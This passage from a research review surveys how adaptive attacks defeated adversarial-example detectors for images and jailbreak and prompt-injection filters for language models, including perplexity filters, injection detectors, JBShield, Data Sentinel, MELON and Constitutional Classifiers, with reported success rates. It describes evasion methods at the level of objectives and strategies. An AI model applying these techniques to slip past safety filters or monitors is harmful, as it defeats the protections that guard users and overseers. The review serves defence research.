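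They also tested an attacker who knew about the detector. This attacker ran projected gradient descent on the average loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, so that the wrong label would survive the noise. The detector still caught 71.4% of the attacks while rejecting 4.5% of clean images. They had tried an attack that computed gradients through the detector itself, but it worked less well. They concluded that "even an adversary aware of the defense cannot evade our detector".

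Tramèr and colleagues looked for the reason by splitting T into two parts:

s₁ = E[ Z(x + η)ᵢ − Z(x + η)_y ]

s₂ = Z(x)_y − Z(x)ᵢ

The part s₁ measures sensitivity to noise, and is large when noise often makes class i overtake class y. The part s₂ measures confidence, and is large when class y is far ahead on the image without noise. Their sum is T, so an attack has to keep the sum low. The following invented numbers show how different attacks do, if the threshold is 3:

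| Image | Confidence, s₂ | Sensitivity to noise, s₁ | T | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless image | 8 | −7 | 1 | Accepted |
| Standard projected gradient descent | 30 | −12 | 18 | Rejected |
| Attack that makes the smallest change | 1 | 4 | 5 | Rejected |
| Projected gradient descent averaged over noise | 30 | −20 | 10 | Rejected |
| Attack that imitates a harmless image | 8 | −7 | 1 | Accepted |

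Standard projected gradient descent fails because it makes the classifier far too confident. The attack that makes the smallest change leaves the classifier with low confidence, but its result is so close to the decision boundary that a little noise reverses the misclassification. Averaging over noise, as Roth and colleagues did, lowers s₁ but leaves s₂ abnormally high.

Roth and colleagues took the averaging method from Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout randomisation. It suited that detector, which only checks whether repeated runs agree, so an overconfident image passes easily. Roth and colleagues' detector also reacts to excess confidence, which the method does not prevent. Consistent with this, they found that attacked images were on average farther from the nearest border than natural ones (0.37 against 0.27 in L2 distance). They took this only as proof that the detector did not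 rely on attacked images being too close to a border.

Tramèr and colleagues first attacked the confidence part. They picked a harmless image x* from another class and altered the original until its logits matched those of x*, by minimising

‖Z(x′) − Z(x*)‖²

The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the altered images. The version with ten sources of noise, which processes thousands of noisy copies of every image, caught 10% because of its looser thresholds. In the final attack, Tramèr and colleagues averaged the matching loss over noise so that the noisy logits matched too, and detection fell to 0%, below the false-positive rate.

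Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently found almost the same attack. It made an adversarial image's logits match the average logits of harmless images in the target class, both with and without noise. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector caught at most 2.2% of these adversarial images at any of the four noise levels they tried. They also repeated the attack that only averages over noise, and the detector caught between 49% and 88% of those images at the same false-positive rate. The two attacks had the same budget and differed mainly in their objectives.

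Hosseini and colleagues then tried to repair the detector. They trained a small network on the logits of their new attack, and it caught 63% of further examples from that attack, but only 1.7% after they changed the attack to target the new network as well. Next they spent 25 rounds alternately attacking the detector and retraining it. The final detector caught 83% of the original imitation attacks but 2.9% of attacks aimed at it. They concluded that no detector can rely on logits. Their evidence covers one ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues point out that matching another image's logits is hard on an adversarially trained model, and they leave open how well the detector would work with such a model.

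### Adaptive tests became common

Roth and colleagues tested their defence against an adaptive attack, as many others did. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Defences kept failing because many authors tested their own with an attack that had broken an earlier defence, making few changes to it.

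The defence ME-Net, for example, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Its developers tested it with a standard method for approximating the gradient of an operation that has none, but did not average the gradients over the random deletions. They instead repeated the whole attack several times, which rarely helps if every gradient within each attempt is unreliable. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 gradients at each step of the attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 35% to 15%.

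Tramèr and colleagues suspect that attackers are partly to blame. Papers that break defences usually present only the final attack, without the failed attempts or the reasoning that led to it, so readers can copy the attack but don't learn how to devise a new one. Tramèr and colleagues therefore also described their failed attempts and warned against using their attacks as templates, because for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it.

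Automated attacks have not solved the problem either. AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard, only partly succeeded against two defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely, and it cannot be applied directly to many detectors. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) again reported a partial break that needed only existing techniques. It also warns that adaptive attacks can themselves contain bugs.

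A stronger attack does not expose or correct every testing error. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes tests of a guardrail that kept the attack, prompts, defence and judge the same. The guardrail's benefit was statistically significant in three of four settings or in none, depending only on which text the testers placed in one of the guardrail's internal fields. The testers' mistake was to give the defence information it should not have had.

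### Confirming a defence and trying to break it

Researchers who have spent months on a defence can easily take a failed attack as good news. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns about this and advises them, once they have built a defence, to try as hard as possible to show that it does not work. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) compares a robustness claim to a mathematical proof, which is hard to get right. A proof is not accepted until others have checked it, and the paper argues that a defence should likewise be presumed weak until its developers show otherwise. In practice, attackers have often had to produce working adversarial examples before anyone withdrew the claim.

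Authors have more incentive to confirm that their defence works than to break it. If they find a strong attack, they have to weaken the claim or give up the paper, while a rival who finds the same attack can publish it. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that defenders face an unfairly high standard, because readers expect a defence to work across many models, datasets and attackers, while attack papers often test under favourable conditions. But for someone who relies on a defence, one working attack within its stated limits is enough to refute the claim.

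Zhang also counted the papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. But in this sample, the three machine-learning conferences from which Tramèr and colleagues took their thirteen defences had slightly more defence papers than attack papers. A shortage of defence research therefore doesn't explain why those thirteen failed, and the counts don't measure how carefully researchers tested their defences.

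Some authors stopped testing when the next attack looked too difficult. In 2018, one team tested a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image. Their attacks on a small set of fixed patterns left accuracy at 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues sampled the patterns at random during the attack instead of trying them all, and accuracy fell to zero. Others overlooked evidence they already had. Carlini (2024) writes in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that the figures in the paper on Sabre, the filter whose code hid the useful gradient, contained everything needed to see that the evaluation was wrong.

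Limited time is only part of the explanation, since Carlini and three colleagues broke all thirteen defences in two months. They had much more practice than most authors, but they also responded differently when an attack failed. Dropout randomisation still detected 60% of adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, so they investigated why the attack had failed. Roth and colleagues published their detector's 71% detection rate against their own adaptive attack, calling it "remarkably high".

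## Has the same happened to filters for language models?

When researchers tailored attacks to the design of each language model filter they tested, most of the filters failed, as most image detectors had.

A filter for a language model can check a prompt before the model processes it, an email or web page that the model retrieves, or the answer before the user sees it. Like an image detector, it computes a score and compares it with a threshold. Many filters are small language models trained on harmless and malicious examples, and their score is the estimated probability that a text is an attack. Others prompt a large language model to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a text contains an attack. That answer depends on the probability the model assigns to each reply, so an attacker with white-box access can lower the probability of "yes" like any other score.

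The two main attacks on language models are jailbreaks, where a user's input gets the model to break its rules, and prompt injections, where text planted by a third party redirects the model. Injections are especially dangerous when the model is an agent, meaning it can use tools, for instance to send email or make payments.

### The perplexity filters of 2023

In 2023, Zou and colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that automatically searches for a string of tokens to add to a forbidden request so that the model complies. The strings were usually gibberish, which suggested a simple filter. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

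log PPL = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), summed over i from 1 to n

where p is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. If every token has a probability of 1 in 5,000, it is 5,000. The filter refuses any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

A long prompt can hide a short piece of gibberish from a filter that scores only the whole text. Ninety tokens of ordinary text with a perplexity of about 20, combined with ten tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 5,000, have an overall perplexity of only about 35. A windowed filter also scores short stretches of the text, so it would find the gibberish.

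In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both versions on five small models. GCG succeeded on 79% of requests to one of them, Vicuna-7B, when it had no filter. On every model, each filter caught at least 99% of the attack prompts.

Jain and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack whose loss included a penalty for perplexity. With a small penalty, almost all the prompts passed the basic filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. With a larger penalty, the attack worked no better than asking without an attack. They suggested that filters might be stronger for text than for images, but that better attack algorithms might change this. On average, the basic filter refused 6% of ordinary prompts and the windowed one 9%, and they considered these rates too high for a filter used alone. According to the survey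 *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), Alon and Kamfonas, who studied perplexity filters in the same year as Jain and colleagues, also found that perplexity alone caused many false positives.

Researchers soon developed better attacks. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) used a random search that replaces a token only if the change lowers the loss and the new prompt still passes the filter. This avoids having to choose a weight for a penalty. On Llama2-7b, the search succeeded on 90% of 50 requests without a filter and on 62% with each of three perplexity filters, including the two designs from 2023. Boreiko and colleagues concluded that the earlier failed attacks had created "a false sense of security".

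The filters still reduced the success of the non-adaptive versions of the two best attacks to almost zero, and the windowed filter made the adaptive search take about seven times as much computation. Boreiko and colleagues had set the thresholds to accept 99.9% of harmless text. When they tightened their own filter to accept only 95%, the search could hardly exceed a 25% success rate on Llama2-7b.

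Perplexity also depends on what text the filter's developers consider normal. Boreiko and colleagues' filter, which they built mainly from English text, refused 0.3% of plainly worded English requests, 29% of the same requests in German and 69% in Finnish. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns of false positives on computer code, web addresses and mathematics. In its tests, perplexity filtering worked extremely well against an attack that produces gibberish, but poorly against one that produces readable text. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) describes malicious documents with a lower perplexity than the average clean document, and calls perplexity filtering "inadequate as a primary defense" against them.

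### Eight defences against prompt injection

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested three detectors and five other defences on two agents built from small open models. The attacker had white-box access and could add a string of tokens to the malicious text. Against a detector, the attack minimised a weighted sum of two losses, much like Metzen and colleagues' "dynamic adversary" for images. One loss was low when the agent was likely to use the attacker's chosen tool, and the other was low when the detector was likely to classify the text as harmless. When the agent and the detector tokenised text differently, the attack alternated between the two losses.

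Protect AI's detector, which was trained on prompt injections, caught 61% of the original attacks but only 1% of the adaptive attacks on one agent and 10% on the other. The perplexity filter caught 65% of strings from ordinary GCG but only 1% from an attack that also kept the text fluent. All eight defences failed more than half the time on every agent they were tested with.

Zhan and colleagues point out that these success rates are higher than those of the original attacks on undefended agents, which were 56% for one agent and 9% for the other. That comparison makes the defences look worse than they are, because the original attacks contained no optimised string. Zhan and colleagues also didn't measure how often the defences interfered with harmless tasks, or test several defences together.

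### Twelve defences and four families of attack

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published a larger test, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). They attacked twelve defences, for most of which the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Three of the defences changed the instructions given to the model, three trained it on known attacks, four used separate detectors, and two relied on a secret check. The researchers did not test Constitutional Classifiers (Anthropic's filters for its own models) or defences that restrict an agent from outside the model.

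All the attacks followed the same loop: propose a text, score the result, keep the best candidates and revise them. They belonged to four families:

- Gradient-based attacks use the model's gradients to choose replacement tokens. Nasr and colleagues used this method on only one defence, because it is still unreliable for text.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model to write texts that earn higher scores.
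- Search attacks ask a language model to improve on earlier attempts, without changing that model's parameters.
- In human red-teaming, more than 500 people competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

Nasr and colleagues ran only the attacks they expected to work best on each defence, rather than all four attacks on all twelve defences. They tested the four detectors with search and with human attackers. The search was allowed up to 800 queries per scenario and had access to the detector's confidence score as well as its verdict. The table shows the results with Gemini-2.5 Pro as the model behind the detector. Attack success is the share of scenarios in which the attacker got the agent to carry out the planted task.

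| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median queries before a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The search succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the detectors. It succeeded less often against PIGuard, at 71%, but the agent using PIGuard completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a detector. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would still provide this protection with a threshold that gave an acceptable false-positive rate. Many successful injections looked like routine office text, with no obvious attempt to override the user's instructions, so a detector that judges text out of context can catch them only by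 also rejecting more harmless text.

The model behind the detector made a large difference. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75% of the time without a detector, 75% with PromptGuard, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe that the search would also defeat these combinations with a larger budget, but they did not test this.

The six defences that changed the model's instructions or training did no better. The attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time against each of them on at least one model. MetaSecAlign, one of the six, had a reported attack success rate of 2% for a fixed set of injections, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

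### Checks that rely on a secret

Data Sentinel and MELON try to detect an injection by its effect on a model. Data Sentinel gives a separate model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the text being checked. If the model fails, the text has probably redirected it, and Data Sentinel rejects the text. The developers trained this model against simulated attackers and reported that it missed almost no attacks.

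Nasr and colleagues tested the defence on two tasks, classifying the sentiment of a text and detecting spam. They used reinforcement learning to find injections that left the checking model able to repeat its key but made the main model do the other task. The attack got past the check in every case, and the main model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as it did with no defence. The successful injections subtly redefined the task rather than telling the model to abandon it.

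MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the instruction probably came from the retrieved text and not from the user. Even without information about MELON's design, the search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama-3.3 70B, because it happened to find injections that worked only in the first run. When the attacker knew the design, the search quickly focused on such injections and succeeded 95% of the time.

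### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

Some filters examine the language model's internal values instead of the text. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, started from the idea that a model recognises a harmful request even when a jailbreak persuades it to comply. Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. JBShield uses the hidden state of the prompt's last token to compute two scores:

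s_toxic = cos( h(p) − average h of harmless prompts, v_toxic )

s_jailbreak = cos( h(p) − average h of harmful prompts, v_jailbreak )

Here h(p) is the hidden state for prompt p. The direction v_toxic is the main difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and v_jailbreak is the main difference between jailbreak prompts and the same kind of harmful request without a jailbreak. The cosine is 1 when two directions match and 0 when they are unrelated. JBShield flags a prompt only if each score reaches its own threshold. A second component then adjusts the hidden states to steer the model towards a safe answer.

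Zhang and colleagues reported that JBShield detected jailbreaks with an average accuracy of 95% and cut their average success rate from 61% to 2%. They also tested adaptive versions of GCG, none of which succeeded on Llama-3-8B.

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, attacked the rule that both scores must be high, since an attacker needs to lower only one of them. They tried several objectives on that model, with 100 harmful requests:

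- Suppressing the model's tendency to refuse worked at most 6% of the time, because JBShield caught nearly every prompt.
- Lowering only the jailbreak score was easy, but the model never gave a harmful answer.
- Lowering only the toxic score worked 50% of the time.
- Lowering the toxic score and suppressing refusal together worked up to 53.4% of the time.

These percentages exclude requests for which the search produced no candidate prompt. Over all 100 requests, each of the last two attacks succeeded 47 times, so the results do not show that suppressing refusal helped. The combined attack also succeeded up to 30.7% of the time against JBShield's second component. Recalibrating the detector with different amounts of data still left attack success between 44% and 64%. Derya and Sunar could not find a detailed description or code for the original adaptive attack, so it is unclear why that attack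 failed.

They then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). For each prompt, RTV measures how closely the model's hidden states match a "refusal direction" at three layers for each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It flags the prompt if these numbers are unusually far from both those of ordinary harmless prompts and those of plainly worded harmful ones. A plainly worded harmful request can therefore pass, and the model itself has to refuse it. Unlike JBShield, RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks.

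At a false-positive rate of 5%, RTV caught all 164 prompts made to attack JBShield, and at 1% it caught 133 (81%). It did worse than JBShield on fluent jailbreaks that weren't designed to evade either defence, catching 58% of those from an attack called PAIR, while JBShield caught 77%. Derya and Sunar's best adaptive attack on RTV succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield.

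That 7% may be too low, because the formula they print for the attack appears to contain a mistake. In its simpler version, the attack minimises

−cos(r, h) + λ / (d² + ε)

where r is the refusal direction, h the hidden state, d the distance from the harmless prompts, ε a tiny constant and λ the weight on evading the detector. The last term shrinks as d grows, so minimising it moves the prompt away from the harmless group, which makes detection more likely. The stronger version has the same term. Derya and Sunar tried five values of λ and the smallest worked best, as one would expect if the term were hindering the attack. If their code uses this formula, a corrected attack could do much better. If the formula is only a misprint, RTV has survived one family of attacks on one model.

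### Tests of newer filters

Some developers now call attacks "adaptive" even when they are designed with little knowledge of the filter. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a jailbreak defence with several components. One of its two adaptive tests added standard injection patterns to existing jailbreaks. The other replaced words with synonyms to evade the component that looks up similar known attacks. More prompts evaded that component, but the whole system caught more of them than before. This result is little evidence of how the system would perform against an attack on all its components at once, because the test targeted only one.

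*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) compares detectors that read internal values, using attacks revised to succeed more often against the model. The attacker never received the detector's score, so the attacks were static relative to the detector.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* now includes a small test of the kind missing here. An attacker who knew how one of its detectors compares texts reduced detection from 19 of 20 attacks to none. A separate attack reduced the detection rate of its writing-style detector from 100% to zero, but the full set of filters still caught all 20 inputs. That is encouraging for combined filters, although the attacker targeted only one of them.

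Other researchers have found similar results. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), attacks with a separate penalty for each detector reduced the true-positive rates of existing jailbreak detectors to near zero. Harmless prompts that looked malicious also raised the detectors' false-positive rates. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a check written in ordinary program code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

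Benchmarks are also beginning to change. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) adds a test in which a program uses the agent's response to revise each failed injection until the injection succeeds or the program runs out of attempts.

### How text differs from images

Researchers have not agreed on a perturbation budget for text. Unlike an altered image, a jailbreak does not have to resemble an original, and often no person reads it before the model does. Jain and colleagues proposed limiting the attacker's computation instead, and allowed 513,000 model evaluations in their tests. Boreiko and colleagues limited how unusual the text could be. Nasr and colleagues set no limit on computation in principle, because they do not consider a defence secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. Two attack success rates for the same filter can therefore differ just because one attacker had more attempts.

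Researchers also disagree about how much access to assume an attacker has. Jain and colleagues regard robustness to white-box attacks as only an aspiration, because companies can keep their models and filters private. They add that someone who has a model's parameters doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers the details of every defence, so that a defence doesn't pass only because the testers don't know how it works.

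Text is also harder to search than images. An attacker can adjust a pixel's brightness slightly but has to replace a token with a different one, which can change the model's answer unpredictably, so the gradient is only a rough guide to which replacement will help. GCG typically tries 512 replacements at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries, to produce a string of 20 tokens. Jain and colleagues estimated that such attacks needed 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images. A failed gradient attack is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness for text than for images.

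Success is also harder to define for jailbreaks than for attacks on image classifiers. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but someone has to judge whether an answer to a jailbreak is harmful and useful. Researchers often leave this to another language model, which can be mistaken or fooled, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. Prompt injection is simpler to judge, because a tester can check whether the agent made the forbidden tool call.

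### People against automated search

Simple algorithms break image defences far more reliably than people do, but Nasr and colleagues found the opposite for text. They compared an automated search with human competitors on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries. At least one competitor succeeded in every scenario, and the best competitors needed as few as 50 queries.

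The comparison favours people, because up to 500 of them could try each scenario, while the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, one did slightly better than the search, succeeding in 75%, and the other two did worse. The results also date from 2025, and AI agents that write their own attacks may since have narrowed the gap.

The competition also shows why an average over all attempts can mislead. In one scenario with Gemini-2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard. PromptGuard only blocks text, so it is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Competitors varied in skill and effort, and many resubmitted successful attacks in shorter forms to win prizes, so the rates reflect more than the strength of the defence.

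### What filters still stop

Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors are fairly easy to deploy, can block "some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks", and are a useful but limited part of a wider defence. In their tests, the benefit varied widely between detectors. With Gemini-2.5 Pro, PIGuard reduced the success rate of the fixed attack from 30% to zero, but Model Armor reduced it only to 28%.

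Filters can also make a determined attacker work harder. In one competition scenario, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4% on a version of Gemini-2.5 Pro that reasons before it answers. That reduction could help a service that detects repeated attempts and suspends the account. It helps much less if the attacker can practise on a copy of the system, or if a single success is enough to steal a password or send a payment.

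## Which rejection defences hold up, and on what conditions?

Some rejection defences have kept much of their protection under attacks designed for them, but only within stated limits, such as a small perturbation budget or a narrow definition of a successful attack. Most of these defences also lose accuracy or reject harmless inputs. The evidence is strongest for certified defences, because a proof does not depend on how hard anyone tried to break them.

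### Certified detectors and smoothed classifiers

Developers often certify a detector by interval bound propagation. They start with the range of values each pixel could take within the budget and calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain each logit. Suppose the network has an extra "reject" class. For a picture of a cat, the calculation might put the "cat" logit between 2 and 6, "dog" between −1 and 2.5, and "reject" between 3 and 5. The "dog" and "cat" ranges overlap, so the proof would fail for a classifier without rejection. But "dog" is always lower than "reject", so every altered copy is either labelled "cat" or rejected. The developers then only need to check that the unaltered picture is labelled "cat".

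The calculated ranges are usually wider than the values an attack could produce, so many safe images get no certificate. Developers therefore train the network to keep the ranges narrow, which lowers its accuracy. Sheikholeslami and colleagues' certified detector had a robust accuracy of 37%, compared with about 67% for the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers of the time, though the 67% was measured by running attacks rather than proved.

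Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, gives a proof for L2 changes and works with a network of any design. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies them all and outputs the most common label. If that label has a probability p above one half, no change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ at 0.5, R is 0.64 if p is 90% and 1.16 if p is 99%. The guarantee holds because a small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much.

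Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and abstains if the vote is too close to call. If the certified label is correct, an attacker within distance R can cause a refusal but not a wrong answer, except with a small probability that the user chooses.

More noise extends the guarantee but makes images harder to recognise, and each answer requires running the network many times. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of test images at an L2 distance of 0.5. An L2 guarantee is also poorly suited to attack budgets measured in other norms. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ change of 8/255 can have an L2 size of 1.74, so with σ at 0.5 the guarantee would cover it only if the leading label received more than 99.97% of the vote.

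### Refusing images near a border

Adversarial training doesn't prove robustness, but it usually keeps more accuracy than methods that do, so several groups have added a reject option to adversarially trained classifiers. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object that Tramèr's definition doesn't penalise a classifier for refusing even a barely altered image. They give the example of a self-driving car that refuses to read a slightly altered speed-limit sign, so that a person has to step in. CCAT, a method by Stutz and colleagues, had 75.5% robust accuracy with detection on MNIST against changes of up to 0.4, and refused under 2% of clean digits. Yet for 99.3% of the test digits, some change no larger than 0.02 made it refuse.

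They therefore charge for refusals according to the size r of the change. One of their price lists is

ℓ(r) = (1 − r/ε)ᵗ

With ε at 8/255 and t at 2, the loss for rejecting an image is 1 if the image is clean, 0.56 if it has been changed by 2/255, 0.25 if changed by 4/255, and 0 if changed by the largest allowed amount. Accepting an image and giving it the wrong label always has a loss of 1. The total robust loss is the average, over all images, of the largest loss the attacker can cause on each one.

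A system can keep this loss low by refusing only inputs close to a border between classes. Chen and colleagues start from any two-class classifier and refuse every input within δε of a border, where δ is between 0 and 1. They want the new system to label all changes up to αε correctly, and to label or refuse correctly everything from there to ε. They prove that it does so on every image where the original classifier is robust at the budget

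ε′ = max( (α + δ)ε , (1 − δ)ε )

For example, if ε is 8, δ is ¼ and α is ½, then ε′ is 6. Suppose a clean image is just over 6 from the nearest border. A change of up to 4 leaves the image more than 2 from the border, so the system accepts it and labels it correctly. A change of 8 can move the image across the border, but by less than 2, so the system refuses it. If δ is ½ and α is 0, then ε′ is ε/2, which gives Tramèr's conversion of a classifier into a detector.

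No program can check every input near an image, so Chen and colleagues' defence, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), runs a short attack on the image instead. On CIFAR-10, it takes ten steps of projected gradient descent from the submitted image, with a budget of 0.0055 (about 1.4/255), and rejects the image if the label changes. They chose that budget so that CPR rejects about 5% of the clean images that the classifier gets right.

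An attacker who knows this needs an image x′ that keeps its wrong label after the defence's own attack. Let T(x′) be the image that attack produces and hⱼ the probability of class j. For every wrong class j, Chen and colleagues maximised

log hⱼ(x′) + log hⱼ(T(x′))

Chen and colleagues approximated the gradient through T, which has no simple formula. Their attack objective uses the same wrong class in both terms, so it avoids the inconsistency that had weakened the tests of asymmetrical adversarial training. Other attacks looked for tiny changes that would make CPR reject an image. Chen and colleagues counted a defence as beaten on an image if any of the attacks succeeded.

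### Coupled confidence scores, and a test of both methods

Pang and colleagues instead trained a network to predict when the classifier is wrong. They started from the true confidence, the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. If the classifier gives its chosen label more than 50%, the true confidence is above 50% when that label is right and below 50% when it is wrong, because the probabilities add up to one. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model under attack, rejecting images with low true confidence would raise accuracy on the accepted images from 54% to 89%, while a threshold on ordinary confidence raises it only to 57%.

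The correct label is unknown when the system is in use, so a small extra network A estimates the ratio of true to ordinary confidence. Multiplying the estimate by the ordinary confidence gives a "rectified" confidence. Pang and colleagues proved that 50% still separates right from wrong labels if A is within ξ/2 of the correct ratio and the system first refuses every input whose confidence is not above

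1 / (2 − ξ)

If ξ is 0.5, A may be off by up to 0.25 and the confidence threshold is two thirds. For a correctly labelled input the ideal ratio is 1, so A is at least 0.75. If the input's confidence is above the threshold, its rectified confidence is therefore above 0.75 × ⅔, or 0.5.

An attacker can look for inputs on which A is badly wrong, so this theorem is not a certificate. Pang and colleagues reported consistent gains under several attacks, including adaptive ones. Chen and colleagues re-tested the method alongside CPR on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with thresholds set to refuse 5% of correctly classified clean images. The networks had been trained against changes of up to 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training. The last column uses the penalties listed above, with t set to 2.

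| Defence | Robust accuracy with detection, 8/255 | Robust accuracy with detection, 16/255 | Total robust loss, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 50.0% | 10.5% | 0.507 |
| TRADES with a confidence threshold | 50.0% | 15.1% | 0.503 |
| Pang and colleagues | 48.8% | 11.3% | 0.518 |
| Sheikholeslami and colleagues | 46.7% | 9.5% | 0.533 |
| CCAT | 27.7% | 8.8% | 0.984 |
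| Adversarial training with CPR | 56.7% | 17.1% | 0.443 |
| TRADES with CPR | 57.1% | 21.9% | 0.438 |

The coupled scores did no better than a plain confidence threshold. The 1.2-point gap is within the sampling error for 1,000 images, so it does not show that they did worse. Sheikholeslami and colleagues' detector had the same loss whatever penalty Chen and colleagues set for refusals, so refusing altered images prevented almost no errors.

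CPR gained about seven points over a confidence threshold at 8/255, but the gain disappears in some settings. On MNIST at the training budget, TRADES with CPR had a loss of 0.130, compared with 0.075 for TRADES with a confidence threshold, because CPR refused many altered digits that the classifier could have classified correctly. Chen and colleagues designed both CPR and the attacks on it, so another team might lower its figures further. The claim is at least believable, though, because by Tramèr's theorem, 57% at 8/255 implies that a classifier can reach 57% at 4/255, well below the 79% that the best classifier had already reached.

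Learning a good rejection rule may be difficult for a more basic reason. Training usually minimises a convex loss, which has no false minima for a simple model. Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani (2024) proved in *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* that, for linear classifiers with two classes, minimising a convex loss does not in general minimise the errors that matter for robust rejection. They tested two non-convex replacements, but only on synthetic data.

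### Making jailbreaks expensive

For language models, no one has a comparable proof. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have the narrower aim of making one kind of jailbreak, the universal jailbreak, very hard to find. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, define it as a strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field, such as chemical weapons. They reason that someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps. If each step of a ten-step process had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This is only an illustration, because a persistent attacker can retry a failed step.

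The system has two filters, both language models. One reads the prompt. The other scores the answer after every token and stops it as soon as the score crosses a threshold. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. It also added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak styles.

To test the prototype, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants knew the system's architecture but could not compute gradients through it. Together they spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), although the estimate relies partly on their own accounts and may be too high. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. The most successful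 participant got answers that matched the unprotected model's detail on six questions.

Sharma and colleagues traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a programming error that released up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. They did not count it against the classifiers, but a real attacker would still have had the answers.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical. Sharma and colleagues then built a version with many more harmless training examples and new thresholds. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and used 23.7% more computation. On a large set of automatically generated attacks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. But the paper includes no human red-teaming of this version, so the thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak are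 evidence only for the prototype.

In a public challenge in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). No one got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and one of them, a team of two, used a universal jailbreak. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could not do. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas a company under attack could have updated them.

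### The 2026 successor

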